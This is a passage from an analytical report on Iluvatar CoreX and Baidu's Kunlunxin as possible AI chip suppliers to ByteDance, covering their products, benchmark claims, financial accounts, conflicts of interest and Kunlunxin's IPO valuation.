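Iluvatar CoreX would be by far the smallest of ByteDance's three main domestic suppliers. Its 2025 revenue was about a sixth of Cambricon's, and it lost money in every year from 2022 to 2025. Its sales of inference chips rose more than sevenfold in the first half of 2026. The accounts for those six months contain several hints of a large new customer, but not the customer's name.

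### Founding, leadership and listing

Li Yunpeng, a research director in Oracle's database division, returned to China and founded Iluvatar CoreX in Shanghai in December 2015. According to DoNews, Li wanted to make inference chips for edge devices (equipment, such as cameras, that processes data on the spot) and released the first one in 2019. Within a year, investors were pressing for a switch to general-purpose GPUs, which are built for all kinds of calculation instead of for drawing images. Li disagreed with the switch and left the company.

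Diao Shijing, a former co-president of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, took over. The company powered on its first Tiangai chip in 2021, according to KrASIA's *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval*. DoNews writes that Diao dropped out of contact in July 2022 and Gai Lujiang became chairman and chief executive. Gai still holds both posts and has a background in finance and investment. Engineers who previously worked at AMD, Nvidia and other foreign chipmakers run the technical side.

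DoNews also says Iluvatar CoreX was the first Chinese company to mass-produce a 7-nanometre chip (the term refers to a generation of manufacturing technology). That can only be true of GPUs, because Huawei was already selling phones with 7-nanometre processors in 2018. Yicai Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX's Stock Jumps in Hong Kong Trading Debut* claims more narrowly that the company was the first Chinese designer to mass-produce general-purpose GPUs for both training and inference.

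The company listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It offered 25.43 million shares at HK$144.60 each, according to ACN Newswire's *Iluvatar CoreX's Hong Kong IPO* (2025), and raised about HK$3.7 billion. The Hong Kong public applied for over 400 times the number of shares on offer to them, according to *Kirkland Advises Iluvatar CoreX on its Hong Kong IPO* (2026) by Kirkland & Ellis, which advised the underwriters. The shares opened 31.5% above the issue price, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Climbs in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

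In July the company sold another 14.857 million shares at HK$476, 15% below the previous closing price. The sale raised HK$7.07 billion, nearly twice as much as the January listing, from just over half as many shares. Dina (2026), in *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m*, linked the sale to a rally that had more than tripled the share price. The reports of ByteDance's interest came between the two sales and pushed the price up, so the talks have probably helped Iluvatar CoreX raise money whether or not they led to an order.

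### The chips

The company's filings abbreviate Tiangai to TG and Zhikai to ZK. The table lists the main products, with dates from DoNews, KrASIA and the company.

| Chip | Purpose | Launch | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangai Gen 1 (Tiangai 100) | Training | 2021 | The company's first mass-produced GPU |
| Zhikai Gen 1 and Gen 1X | Inference | 2022 | Sales still growing in June 2026 |
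| Zhikai Gen 2 | Inference | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Small deliveries under way by June 2026 |
| Zhikai Gen 3 | Inference | Mass production due in the second half of 2026 | Apparently still in development in August 2026 |
| Tiangai Gen 4 (Tiangai 300) | Training and inference | July 2026 | Cloud and server companies adapting their systems to it |

At launch, Iluvatar CoreX advertised the first Zhikai as performing 384 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with 32 GB of memory and 800 GB a second of memory bandwidth. For the 20-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that bandwidth limits a single user to 40 tokens a second, half the limit for Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

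The parameters would take up 20 GB of the 32, leaving room for the caches of about 22 conversations of 4,000 tokens each. Each step would then read about 32 GB and take 40 milliseconds:

22 conversations × 25 steps a second = 550 tokens a second

This is close to the 500 output tokens a second assumed earlier for a modest inference chip, but it is an upper bound, and real systems are usually much slower. A model the size of Seed1.5-Thinking would need at least seven of these chips just to hold its 200 billion parameters, before storing any conversations, and the chips would have to exchange data constantly. The first Zhikai therefore suits ByteDance's smaller models better than its largest ones.

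Iluvatar CoreX has made its chips compatible with CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's GPUs. DoNews cites an unnamed industry source who said that in theory more than 80% of existing code would carry over smoothly, and that adapting software takes much less time and money than it does for Ascend or Cambricon chips. If so, ByteDance would need fewer engineers to support a third make of chip. Otherwise, the engineering cost per chip would be high for an order this small. The remaining code could include the most heavily used calculations, which need the most tuning.

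### Which Zhikai ByteDance would probably get

A ByteDance order shipped in 2026 would most likely consist of Zhikai Gen 2 chips. There is fairly good evidence that the talks were mainly about Zhikai. 钛媒体's *字节跳动再出手！国产GPU的好日子，还在后头？*, which relays Yicai's Chinese report, also matches the chips under negotiation to the Zhikai series.

The evidence for which Zhikai generation the order covers is in Iluvatar CoreX's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company attributes the jump in Zhikai revenue partly to "robust sales of an advanced version" of the series, which raised both the number of chips sold and their price. Gen 2 fits that description best, since it had begun shipping a few months earlier, but Gen 1X is also possible. Gen 3 is less likely for most of the order because the company still described its next Zhikai generation as under development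 at the end of August.

The usual estimate of the order's value, 600 million yuan, assumes an average price of 12,000 yuan per chip, but newer chips cost more. Iluvatar CoreX doesn't publish a price, so the two higher prices in the table are illustrative.

| Average Zhikai price | Chips sold in the first half of 2026 | Value of 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 yuan | 54,500 | 600 million yuan |
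| 20,000 yuan | 32,700 | 1 billion yuan |
| 30,000 yuan | 21,800 | 1.5 billion yuan |

At the highest price, the order would be worth more than all of Iluvatar CoreX's 2025 revenue.

### Revenue and the first-half profit

Iluvatar CoreX's revenue rose from 189 million yuan in 2022 to 1.034 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, while its annual loss grew from 554 million yuan to just over 1 billion. The table's figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

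| Period | Total revenue | Zhikai revenue | Tiangai revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 324 million yuan | 87 million | 190 million | −609 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 709 million yuan | 252 million | 394 million | −394 million |
| First half of 2026 | 946 million yuan | 654 million | 262 million | +106 million |

Tiangai chips brought in more than half of revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Zhikai chips accounted for 69% of revenue, and Tiangai sales were a third lower than in the previous half-year. The company compares each half with the same half a year earlier, which shows a 38% rise for Tiangai and hides the recent drop. Customers may have been waiting for the Tiangai 300.

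The profit of 106.3 million yuan did not come from selling chips. Iluvatar CoreX had bought shares in SJ Semiconductor, a chip-packaging company, for 100 million yuan, and by 30 June their market value had risen to 856 million. The company counted the increase as income, although a lock-up period prevented it from selling the shares. Removing all such gains in the value of its investments gives:

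106 million − 760 million = −654 million yuan

On that basis, the company lost slightly more than it did a year earlier. Its reported "adjusted" profit of 246 million yuan includes the same gains.

Iluvatar CoreX's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the chips, was 35.6% for its Zhikai inference chips and 64.5% for its Tiangai training chips. But the company spent 559 million yuan on research and development in six months, more than the 402 million yuan of gross profit from all its GPUs. The shift to Zhikai makes that spending harder to cover, because each yuan of Zhikai sales brings in about half as much gross profit as a yuan of Tiangai sales. If ByteDance got a large discount, its order would bring in even less per yuan.

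### Signs of a large customer in the accounts

Until June 2026 Iluvatar CoreX had mainly supplied government procurement projects, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Standard. Its filings instead list industries such as finance, healthcare and transport. Both descriptions can be right, since many Chinese banks and hospitals are state-owned, but the filings give no figure for government sales.

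Iluvatar CoreX's customers were small by ByteDance's standards. By June 2025 the company had delivered just over 52,000 units in total to more than 290 customers, according to prospectus figures published by the brokerage uSMART. That averages about 180 each. ByteDance alone would take almost as many chips as all of them combined.

The interim results don't name any customers or give the largest customer's share of sales. The annual report's list of sectors using Zhikai chips starts with financial services and doesn't include internet companies, but the interim list starts with "the Internet, AI large models". ByteDance fits both the internet and large-model categories, as do several of its competitors.

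The balance sheet also changed a great deal in six months.

| Item | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | 710 million yuan | 1,968 million |
| Current prepayments, other receivables and other assets | 630 million yuan | 1,942 million |
| Unpaid bills from customers | 577 million yuan | 1,238 million |
| Advance payments from customers (contract liabilities) | 127 million yuan | 54 million |
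| Unpaid bills to suppliers | 31 million yuan | 827 million |
| Bank and other borrowings | 1,009 million yuan | 2,687 million |

Inventories nearly tripled, which suggests the company expected much higher sales in the second half. At a price of 12,000 yuan and a 35.6% margin, a Zhikai chip costs about 7,700 yuan to supply, so 50,000 would cost 386 million yuan. The stock on hand was worth five times that. Some of it must have been for other customers or for the Tiangai 300, and much of it was probably unfinished.

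The second line of the table probably consists largely of payments to suppliers for future deliveries. Together with inventories, it tied up an extra 2.6 billion yuan, which is the main reason operations used 2.8 billion yuan of cash in six months, almost three times the period's revenue. Because the company had to pay for supplies so far ahead of its sales, it had good reason to raise more money in July.

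Customers, by contrast, were paying late. Their unpaid bills exceeded the half-year's revenue, and their advance payments had fallen by more than half. At the end of June, advance payments from all customers came to only 9% of a 600 million yuan order, so Iluvatar can't have been holding a large deposit from ByteDance. ByteDance could still have placed an order. It doesn't seem to have paid Cambricon a deposit either, and a buyer with that much bargaining power can usually pay after delivery.

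Iluvatar CoreX's accounts include an unusual loss of 171 million yuan on server components, which it bought for about 186 million and sold to "certain customers" for 14.8 million. It said it accepted the loss to support long-term strategic relationships. The revenue from these components exactly matches the company's total revenue from Hong Kong, so the buyers were evidently based or served there.

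Selling parts at 8% of their cost could work as a hidden discount on chips. Liu and Cao's sources said that ByteDance had bought Iluvatar's processors at a favourable price. But nothing identifies ByteDance as one of the buyers of the parts, and Iluvatar could have been rewarding any important customer.

### Whether ByteDance signed or received the order

Nothing published by early December 2026 appears to confirm that ByteDance signed a contract for the 50,000 chips or that Iluvatar CoreX delivered them. Neither company has announced an order.

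The first-half sales are nevertheless consistent with Liu and Cao's report that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of chips by 18 June. Zhikai revenue was 402 million yuan higher than in the previous half-year, which is about 33,500 more chips if the average price stayed at 12,000 yuan. If the price rose from 12,000 to 20,000 yuan, the increase was only about 12,000 chips, which would make a purchase on that scale less likely. ByteDance could account for much of the increase, but so could a group of smaller internet and AI companies, especially as the total number of customers rose from over 340 to over 380 in the same six months.

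A contract signed later in the summer is harder to reconcile with the filing, in which Iluvatar CoreX lists the significant events between 30 June and 28 August. The list includes the July share sale and a proposed issue of bonus shares but no large contract, and the company says there were no other significant events that might affect the group. An order worth more than half of the previous year's revenue would seem to qualify, but companies often treat even big sales as ordinary business and leave them off such lists. A contract signed before 30 June wouldn't appear on the list.

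Iluvatar CoreX would need about 2.1 billion yuan of revenue in the second half, more than twice its first-half figure, to reach the 3.04 billion that the broker Huatai forecasts for 2026. A result near that level would show that the company had found large buyers, but would not identify them. Hong Kong's listing rules require annual reports to give the largest customer's share of sales, so the 2026 report, due in spring 2027, should show whether one customer bought on the scale that Reuters described.

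### The Tiangai 300 against Nvidia's H200

Iluvatar CoreX launched the Tiangai 300 in July, a month after the reported talks, and invited journalists to watch it run beside Nvidia's H200 on 28 October. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) says the chip beat the H200 in "selected" workloads, which is a fair summary of the figures in 凤凰网's *国产GPU迈出一大步！天数智芯天垓300实测反超NVIDIA H200* (2026).

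| Test | Result for the Tiangai 300 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model requests from start to finish, with prefill and decode on separate chips | 1.05 times the H200's output per card | Shanghai INESA, July |
| Attention, the calculation that relates tokens to each other, with 64,000 tokens of context | 1.05 times the H200's performance | Iluvatar CoreX |
| Expert layers of GLM-5.3 with 64,000 tokens of context, at equal quality of service for users | 1.15 times the H200's output | Iluvatar CoreX |
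| Agent requests of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 10–30% less delay before the first token | Iluvatar CoreX |
| Generation of images and other media | 2–5% more output | Iluvatar CoreX |
| Recommendation models | 21% more output | Iluvatar CoreX |
| Training Qwen3-32B on eight cards with 8-bit numbers | 1.33 times the output per card of an H100 | Iluvatar CoreX |

GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Qwen3-32B is a dense model from Alibaba. The training comparison uses the older H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200 but less memory. The Tiangai 300's lead over an H200 could therefore be smaller.

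Most of the inference leads are small. A 5% difference can easily come from how well engineers have tuned the software, and a chipmaker has little reason to spend weeks tuning it for a competitor's chip. The lead on agent requests is larger and would be useful to ByteDance, because agents' long prompts take time to process. Recommendation models are also a large part of ByteDance's business.

ServerNews' *Iluvatar CoreX заявила, что ИИ-ускоритель Tiangai 300 обошёл NVIDIA H200* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, gives more detail on an image-generation test. The Tiangai 300 completed every task and produced 0.101 images a second. The H200 completed 87.5% and produced 0.086. That looks like a 17% lead for the Chinese chip, but if the H200's rate counts only completed images, its failures explain most of the gap:

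0.086 ÷ 0.875 = 0.098 images a second

The lead then shrinks to about 3%, in line with the 2–5% the company claims for generating images and other media. A success rate of 87.5% is seven out of eight, so the test may also have been very small. Such failures are more likely to come from software settings or time limits than from chip speed. The Tiangai 300 also took 0.64 seconds longer per task, the only reported measure on which the H200 did better.

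Shanghai INESA, a state-owned technology group in Iluvatar CoreX's home city, ran the only test by an outside organisation. 凤凰网 calls it a third-party test but doesn't name the model or give the prompt length, the number of simultaneous users or the software used on the Nvidia side, so nobody else can repeat it. The test is better evidence than the company's own measurements and shows a similarly small lead, but it is much weaker evidence than a public benchmark that any chipmaker can enter under the same rules.

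None of these reports gives the chip's price or power consumption, which matter as much as speed to a company buying tens of thousands of chips. Iluvatar claims that its new rack system, the IXL144, cuts the cost per million tokens by about 40% compared with "mainstream international" systems. That saving depends heavily on the price it assumed for the Nvidia hardware. H200 servers in mainland China cost about three times as much in October as they had a year earlier, so almost any domestic alternative would look cheap in a comparison at Chinese prices.

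The rack's memory raises a question about what the company counts as one GPU. 凤凰网 gives the Tiangai 300 144 GB of memory and the rack 144 GPUs with about 10.1 TB in total. But 144 chips with 144 GB each would have twice that:

144 × 144 GB = 20.7 TB

72 × 144 GB = 10.4 TB, or 10.1 TB if a terabyte is 1,024 GB

The match with 72 is close enough to suggest that each Tiangai 300 card contains two 72 GB GPUs. Alternatively, the rack could use a version with less memory. A two-GPU card would not be unusual, since Nvidia's B200 also has two processors, but it would mean that Iluvatar CoreX needs two to match the single processor in an H200. That would probably make the card more expensive to manufacture.

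ByteDance could buy the Tiangai 300, though more likely in 2027 than in 2026. In July, 钛媒体's *天数智芯WAIC发布新一代通用GPU旗舰天垓300，对标Hopper* (2026) described the chip as ready for large-scale use but said Chinese cloud and server companies were still adapting their systems to it. 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*, a trade-press report on the October demonstration, argued that competition among Chinese GPU makers was shifting from raw speed to software, system-wide efficiency and delivery.

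According to DoNews, Iluvatar CoreX planned to introduce its Tianshu design in 2025, two designs in 2026 that would match and then surpass Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a fourth in 2027 that would surpass Blackwell's successor, Rubin. The first product to use Tianshu, the Tiangai 300, came out in July 2026 with results close to those of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. If the planned dates refer to chips on sale rather than finished designs, the company is at least half a year behind.

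## Baidu's Kunlunxin as a supplier to rival companies

Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 AI chips in 2025, according to IDC figures in 钛媒体, while Iluvatar CoreX shipped 45,000. But Kunlunxin belongs to Baidu, which competes with ByteDance in chatbots, search and cloud computing.

### From a Baidu project to outside sales

Baidu started its AI accelerator project in 2011 to make searches cheaper to run. The project used FPGAs, chips that a buyer can reconfigure for a particular task. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, recalled that each chip cost $10,000 to buy, while Baidu could make its own for 20,000 yuan, or about $3,000, according to 钛媒体. Baidu released its first Kunlun AI chip in 2018.

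In April 2021 Baidu turned the chip division into a separate company, Kunlunxin, and brought in outside investors at a valuation of 13 billion yuan. Over 90% of the new company's revenue still came from Baidu.

Outside customers provided more than half of Kunlunxin's revenue by the end of 2025, according to 钛媒体. That would make Kunlunxin a true merchant supplier, one that sells chips to outside customers and not only to its parent company. Pandaily's *Baidu Plans Spin-Off of Kunlunxin Chip Unit for Independent Hong Kong Listing* puts the outside share at around 40%.

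A prospectus would settle the matter, but Kunlunxin filed for its Hong Kong listing confidentially and does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Press reports allow only a rough test. In KrASIA's *Baidu's Kunlunxin plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025), the company projects annual revenue of 3.5 billion yuan, apparently for 2025. Longport's *Kunlun Xin is sprinting for a Hong Kong IPO* mentions a server order of nearly 1 billion yuan from China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator. If outside customers provided half the revenue and the whole order fell in 2025, then:

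outside sales = 3.5 billion × 0.5 = 1.75 billion yuan

outside share without China Mobile = (1.75 − 1) ÷ (3.5 − 1) = 30%

China Mobile, a state-owned company, could therefore account for most of the outside sales. The calculation probably overstates its importance, because Kunlunxin may have delivered part of the order in another year and some of the money may have gone to makers of other server parts. Even so, a single contract could easily move the share from 40% to 50%.

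The outside share also depends on how Kunlunxin accounts for chips in Baidu's cloud. If an outside company rents Kunlunxin chips from Baidu, Kunlunxin's accounts would normally show a sale to Baidu, its parent, because Baidu bought the chips. Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips rose 191% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). If Baidu met much of that demand with Kunlunxin chips, the outside share could have fallen in 2026 even while outside sales grew.

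Very little is public about the size of other orders.

| Company | Business | Reported relationship with Kunlunxin |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Telecoms operator | Server order of nearly 1 billion yuan |
| China Merchants Bank | Banking | Major customer, no amount given |
| Tencent | Games, messaging and cloud | Already a customer in June 2026, no amount given |
| Pinduoduo | E-commerce | Buyer, no amount given |
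| ByteDance | Video apps, chatbots and cloud | "Considering" the chips in mid-June 2026; a person close to the company denied any intention two weeks later |

The evidence linking Tencent to Kunlunxin comes from one anonymous source in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, and from 钛媒体, which also names Pinduoduo. No report since the June denial appears to show ByteDance buying Kunlunxin chips.

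Kunlunxin's projected revenue and IDC's shipment count give an average price:

3.5 billion yuan ÷ 116,000 = about 30,000 yuan per chip

That is two and a half times the average price of a Zhikai chip and a little over half of Cambricon's average. The figure includes chips that Kunlunxin sold to its parent, Baidu, possibly on special terms, so an outside buyer might pay more or less.

### The P800 and its successors

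Kunlunxin's main product in June 2026 was the P800, which it had been mass-producing since 2024. 凤凰网's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026) reports that the chip has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory and performs 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is 11% faster than Nvidia's A100 and more than twice as fast as the H20.

ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking has 200 billion parameters, which would take up 200 GB at one byte each. Three P800s could hold a model of that size and have 88 GB left for users' conversations, while it would take seven first-generation Zhikai chips to hold the parameters alone. The P800's speed in generating answers can't be estimated from these specifications because they don't include its memory bandwidth.

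Software also makes a large difference. A promotional article on Caixin's website, *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), describes how Baidu used an automated research system, ERNIE Evolve, to speed up one of its models on the P800. The system proposed code changes, tested them and recorded what worked. The best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the original and passed every correctness check. In one failed attempt, the system replaced Baidu's specialised code for communication between chips with a general-purpose version, and the model ran 14% slower.

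A sixfold gain is possible only if the starting version used the chip poorly. This suggests that a new customer running its own model could get only a small fraction of the P800's potential until its engineers had done similar work. The result does not measure how the P800 compares with other chips.

Baidu designed the next chip, the M100, for inference, announced it in November 2025 and first displayed it in July 2026. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes it as a good-value competitor to the H20, made through an entirely Chinese supply chain, with slightly less memory than the H20's 96 GB. How well it competes will depend largely on whether its memory bandwidth comes close to the H20's 4 TB a second.

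Baidu has given two accounts of when customers can have the M100. On 12 November 2026 it said the chip had come to market on schedule, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026). In its quarterly results four days later, Baidu said the chip was likely to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 第一财经 (Yicai)'s *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Both statements could be true if customers could order the chip or receive samples before mass production began. But ByteDance couldn't have received tens of thousands of M100s by mid-November, so any large Kunlunxin purchase before then would have consisted of P800s.

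The table lists these products and the later ones on Baidu's roadmap, which 东方财富网's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026) sets out.

| Product | Purpose | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P800 | Training and inference | In mass production since 2024 |
| M100 | Inference | Baidu expects it to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026 |
| M300 | Training and inference | Planned for 2027, no detailed specifications |
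| Several chips with a new "N" architecture | Not specified | Planned for 2028 |
| Tianchi 256 | System of 256 P800s | First switched on in April 2026 |
| Tianchi 1,024 | System of 1,024 chips | Commercial use planned for 2027 |

Kunlunxin is also developing another P-series chip to compete with Huawei's Ascend 950. If its inference and training chips both arrive on time, ByteDance could in principle buy from it for either purpose. In November 2025 Baidu planned to launch the M300 in early 2027, but a year later it gave the date only as 2027.

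### Clusters and linked systems

In April 2025 Baidu switched on a cluster of about 32,000 P800s. In peak 16-bit arithmetic, it equals roughly 11,000 of Nvidia's H200s, close to the number that ByteDance had reportedly received by August 2026:

32,000 × 345 ÷ 988 = about 11,200

The real equivalent is probably lower because Nvidia has better software. Keeping a cluster productive is also much harder than switching it on, and this one is more than three times the size of the 9,600-GPU job in which ByteDance had to deal with frequent faults.

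A Baidu executive said in August that Kunlunxin had delivered several P800 clusters of 10,000 chips or more in 2025, according to ITBear's *百度高管：昆仑芯上市稳步推进，2025年已交付多个万卡级P800集群* (2026). Three such clusters would use at least 30,000 chips, a quarter of the year's shipments. Kunlunxin has evidently handled orders on the scale that Reuters reported for Iluvatar CoreX, though some or all of these clusters may have gone to Baidu.

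The Tianchi systems are for models too large for a few chips to handle. Each connects its chips through a fast internal network so they can work almost as a single machine. 凤凰网 reports that the 256-chip version has 25% more throughput than the previous generation and is 50% more efficient at inference.

Baidu says that the 1,024-chip system will support training a model with 5 trillion parameters. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the system has to keep the corrections it is making as well as the parameters themselves. If each chip had the P800's 96 GB, then:

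memory needed = 5 trillion × 16 bytes = 80 TB

memory available = 1,024 × 96 GB = 98 TB

The model would fit in memory, with a little room for intermediate results, but a single system of this size would probably take far too long to train it from scratch.

### The risks of buying from Baidu

ByteDance would be paying a competitor if it bought chips from Baidu's Kunlunxin. Reuters gave no quantity for Kunlunxin, but 50,000 chips at 30,000 yuan each would cost 1.5 billion yuan. If Kunlunxin's gross margin fell between those of Iluvatar CoreX's two product lines, 35.6% and 64.5%, it would earn about 534 million to 968 million yuan in gross profit on that order.

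That would be noticeable in Baidu's accounts. Its main business, which excludes the video service iQiyi, made an operating profit of 1.69 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, less than half that of the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026). But Baidu also held 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments, according to 凤凰网's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). Baidu can afford to develop chips and chatbots without ByteDance's money, so the money would make little difference to what it could do.

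Information about ByteDance could be worth more to Baidu than the revenue from selling it chips. A chipmaker needs to know months ahead how many chips a customer wants and when, and Baidu could use that schedule to estimate how much capacity ByteDance was adding. Kunlunxin engineers helping to tune the software might also learn the structure of unreleased models, the length of typical prompts and the number of requests each chip handles. Baidu could then work out roughly what each answer cost ByteDance and how far ByteDance could cut its prices.

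ByteDance could limit what it reveals by buying standard chips and doing the tuning itself. Under the earlier assumption of 100 engineers at about 71 million yuan a year, this would add 5% a year to the cost of a 1.5 billion yuan order. ByteDance would also lose the help of the engineers who know the P800 best. Some of the information is already partly public, since Volcano Engine publishes its token counts and prices, and ByteDance's research papers describe the size of some models.

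The most serious risk for ByteDance is probably supply. Baidu rents out AI chips to its cloud customers, and the three largest by contract value signed multi-year renewals in 2026, according to the promotional article on Caixin's website. If Kunlunxin had too few chips for everyone, Baidu would have a strong reason to serve those customers before a competitor, and ByteDance's orders could arrive late. Iluvatar CoreX has no comparable cloud business to favour.

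### Why Baidu might still want the sale

Baidu's advertising revenue fell by 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its main business became less profitable even though its cloud revenue almost doubled. It spent 7.3 billion yuan on capital investment in the quarter and had negative free cash flow of 4.7 billion yuan, so customers who pay for chips up front would be useful. Outside orders also spread the cost of designing a chip over more units. A hypothetical design cost of 1 billion yuan would come to 10,000 yuan per chip for 100,000 chips, or about 6,700 yuan per chip if outside orders added another 50,000.

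Selling to ByteDance has a drawback for Baidu too, because it would be supplying hardware for Doubao, a product that is drawing away its users. Baidu's main app lost about 40 million monthly users between the second quarter and September 2026, falling to 604 million, while Doubao reached 419 million. 凤凰网 attributes part of the decline to users taking their questions to Doubao and similar services.

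Refusing to sell chips to ByteDance would protect Baidu only if ByteDance had no good alternative. ByteDance has several, so Baidu would probably lose the sale without slowing Doubao much. A severe shortage would change this by making the withheld chips harder to replace.

Baidu also has a reason to keep customers' information confidential. If it used one customer's plans to compete with that customer, Tencent and other buyers could leave, and outside customers may provide half of Kunlunxin's revenue. This protection is stronger than it would have been in 2021, when nearly all the revenue came from Baidu. But it depends on customers finding out, and a competitor can use a delivery schedule without leaving any sign.

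### Other companies that supply their rivals

Chinese technology companies already buy AI chips from Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing. 钛媒体 estimates that Alibaba buys about 150,000 Ascend chips a year and Tencent 40,000 to 50,000. ByteDance also places large orders with Huawei, so it does not rule out buying from a cloud rival. But Huawei competes with ByteDance mainly for business customers, while Baidu also competes for Doubao's users. Huawei's chips are also harder to replace than Baidu's.

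Google is the best-known example outside China of a company supplying AI chips to a rival. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic does well, whereas Baidu has no comparable interest in ByteDance's success.

Tencent is the closest precedent because it reportedly buys Kunlunxin chips even though its Yuanbao chatbot competes with Baidu's AI products. But its purchases could be a small trial, and it has an alternative in Enflame, which it partly owns. Tencent's purchases and Huawei's sales still suggest that large companies will accept a supplier's conflict of interest if they need the chips enough.

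### What a separate listing would change

In its January 2026 filing, Baidu said it wanted to list Kunlunxin separately mainly to show the chip company's own value and make its operations and finances more transparent, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Baidu’s AI chip arm Kunlunxin secretly files for HK IPO*. DIGITIMES adds that the listing would let Kunlunxin raise capital directly and strengthen its profile with customers and suppliers.

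Disclosure would be the most useful change for a customer such as ByteDance. Hong Kong's rules require a listed subsidiary to report significant dealings with its parent. For large continuing sales, it has to set annual limits and get approval from shareholders other than the parent. ByteDance could then see roughly how much of Kunlunxin's output Baidu intended to buy. Outside shareholders would also have a reason to object if Baidu turned away profitable orders to protect its chatbot.

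These rules exist to protect shareholders and do much less to protect customers. Baidu, which will remain the controlling shareholder after the listing (Caixin Global, 2026), could appoint directors who see sales forecasts, and the rules don't guarantee that a competitor's orders will be filled in turn. ByteDance would still need a contract with delivery penalties and limits on who at Baidu could see its information.

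### The listing plans and the $50 billion valuation

Baidu was considering listing Kunlunxin in Hong Kong by early December 2025, when sources valued Kunlunxin at $3 billion or more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Baidu Is Said to Weigh Hong Kong IPO for AI Chip Unit* (2025). Kunlunxin applied confidentially for the listing on 1 January 2026, and Baidu announced the application the next day.

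In May Kunlunxin entered the tutoring stage for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology companies. During this stage, advisers prepare a company and its managers for a formal application. Kunlunxin can still pursue a Hong Kong listing, because Chinese companies can sell separate classes of shares in both places.

A report that Kunlunxin was targeting a $50 billion valuation in its Hong Kong IPO appeared on 28 June. The Information based the report on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the report, and its headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars.

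| Date | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 13 billion yuan | First outside investment |
| July 2025 | 21 billion yuan | After the Series D investment |
| June 2026 | $50 billion (about 338 billion yuan) | Reported target for the listing |

Kunlunxin's $50 billion target was 16 times its valuation in July 2025. Based on annual revenue of 3.5 billion yuan, the earlier valuation was 6 times sales and the new target was about 97 times sales. Much of the increase probably came from stock market conditions. At the end of June, Cambricon's market value passed 1 trillion yuan, or 154 times its 2025 revenue, which made Kunlunxin's target look moderate by comparison. Companies raised nearly $44 billion from share sales in Hong Kong in the first half of the year, according to *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026).

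### Chips as a condition of buying shares

The Information also reported that Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times the value of the shares they wanted. This can't have applied to every investor. Longport gives a target of up to $2 billion for the share sale, so the condition would have required:

$2 billion × 3 = $6 billion of chips

$2 billion × 7 = $14 billion of chips

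That is 12 to 27 times the projected annual revenue. At 30,000 yuan each, it would be at least 1.3 million chips, and Kunlunxin shipped 116,000 in 2025. Kunlunxin must have been asking only some investors to buy chips, presumably companies that could use them, or giving investors many years to buy.

For those investors, a rise in the share price could act as a discount on the chips. An investor who bought 100 million yuan of shares would have to buy between 300 million and 700 million yuan of chips. Iluvatar CoreX's shares opened 31.5% above their issue price in January. A similar gain would be worth 31.5 million yuan, or 4.5% to 10.5% of the cost of the chips. However, large investors who receive a guaranteed allocation in a Hong Kong listing usually have to hold their shares for six months, so they might never realise that gain.

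The arrangement would also make Kunlunxin's sales harder to interpret. A company might buy chips mainly to get the shares, and the extra revenue would help justify the share price. Investors would need to know how many customers would have bought the same chips without the shares.

### Why ByteDance's name would matter to investors

A ByteDance order with no shares attached would be much better evidence of demand. ByteDance can compare Kunlunxin's chips with those of Huawei and Cambricon, and it has reasons to avoid Baidu. If it bought Kunlunxin's chips anyway, investors could conclude that they were good enough, or scarce enough, to outweigh the conflict of interest.

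The order would also change Kunlunxin's mix of customers. Adding 1.5 billion yuan to the projected 3.5 billion would increase revenue by 43%. If outside customers had provided half of the original amount, their share would rise to 65%:

(1.75 + 1.5) ÷ (3.5 + 1.5) = 65%

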